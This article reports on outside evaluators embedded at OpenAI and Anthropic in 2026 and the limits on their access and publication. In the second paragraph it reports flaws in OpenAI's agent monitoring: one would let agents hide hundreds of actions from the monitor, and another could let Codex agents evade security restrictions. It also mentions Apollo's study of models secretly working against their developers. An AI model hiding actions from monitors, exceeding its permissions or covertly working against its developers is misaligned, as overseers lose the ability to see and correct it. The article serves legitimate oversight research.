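Most of the published figures on server-side filters come from the companies that run them. Outsiders can try to jailbreak a public model, but they can't measure how much misuse the filters miss or check whether the monitoring works as described. If the provider doesn't disclose a fault, customers may never find out about it.

One remedy is to let outsiders work inside the company. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions.

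CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its live safeguards, but that the researchers had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders find faults the company has missed, but readers of the summary can't judge how serious those faults were.

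**METR at Anthropic.** In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

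Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR still can't access the model's architecture, legally privileged documents or customer data, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. By contrast, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

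These terms took some negotiation. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that began before the embedded programme. It states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

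Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

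Six people also can't examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Banks, by comparison, have large teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure.

Another difficulty is how to fund evaluators. Anthropic says they should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) admits there is no settled system for funding this work.

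In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors "employee-like access". The agreements the company announced with four assessors on November 16 are narrower.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
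| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on speech may matter as much as those on access. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It is taking no payment and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

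Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, which would help outsiders discover problems they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

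Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with this much control over an investigation can't call it independent. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. The article also notes that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it considered less reliable than people.

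In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Zvi welcomes the assessments but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also focus on how models behave during training and inside the company, so they will reveal little about the filters on the public service. METR has much wider access at Anthropic, but it has no customer data, so it can't read the real conversations that would show how much misuse gets past the filters.
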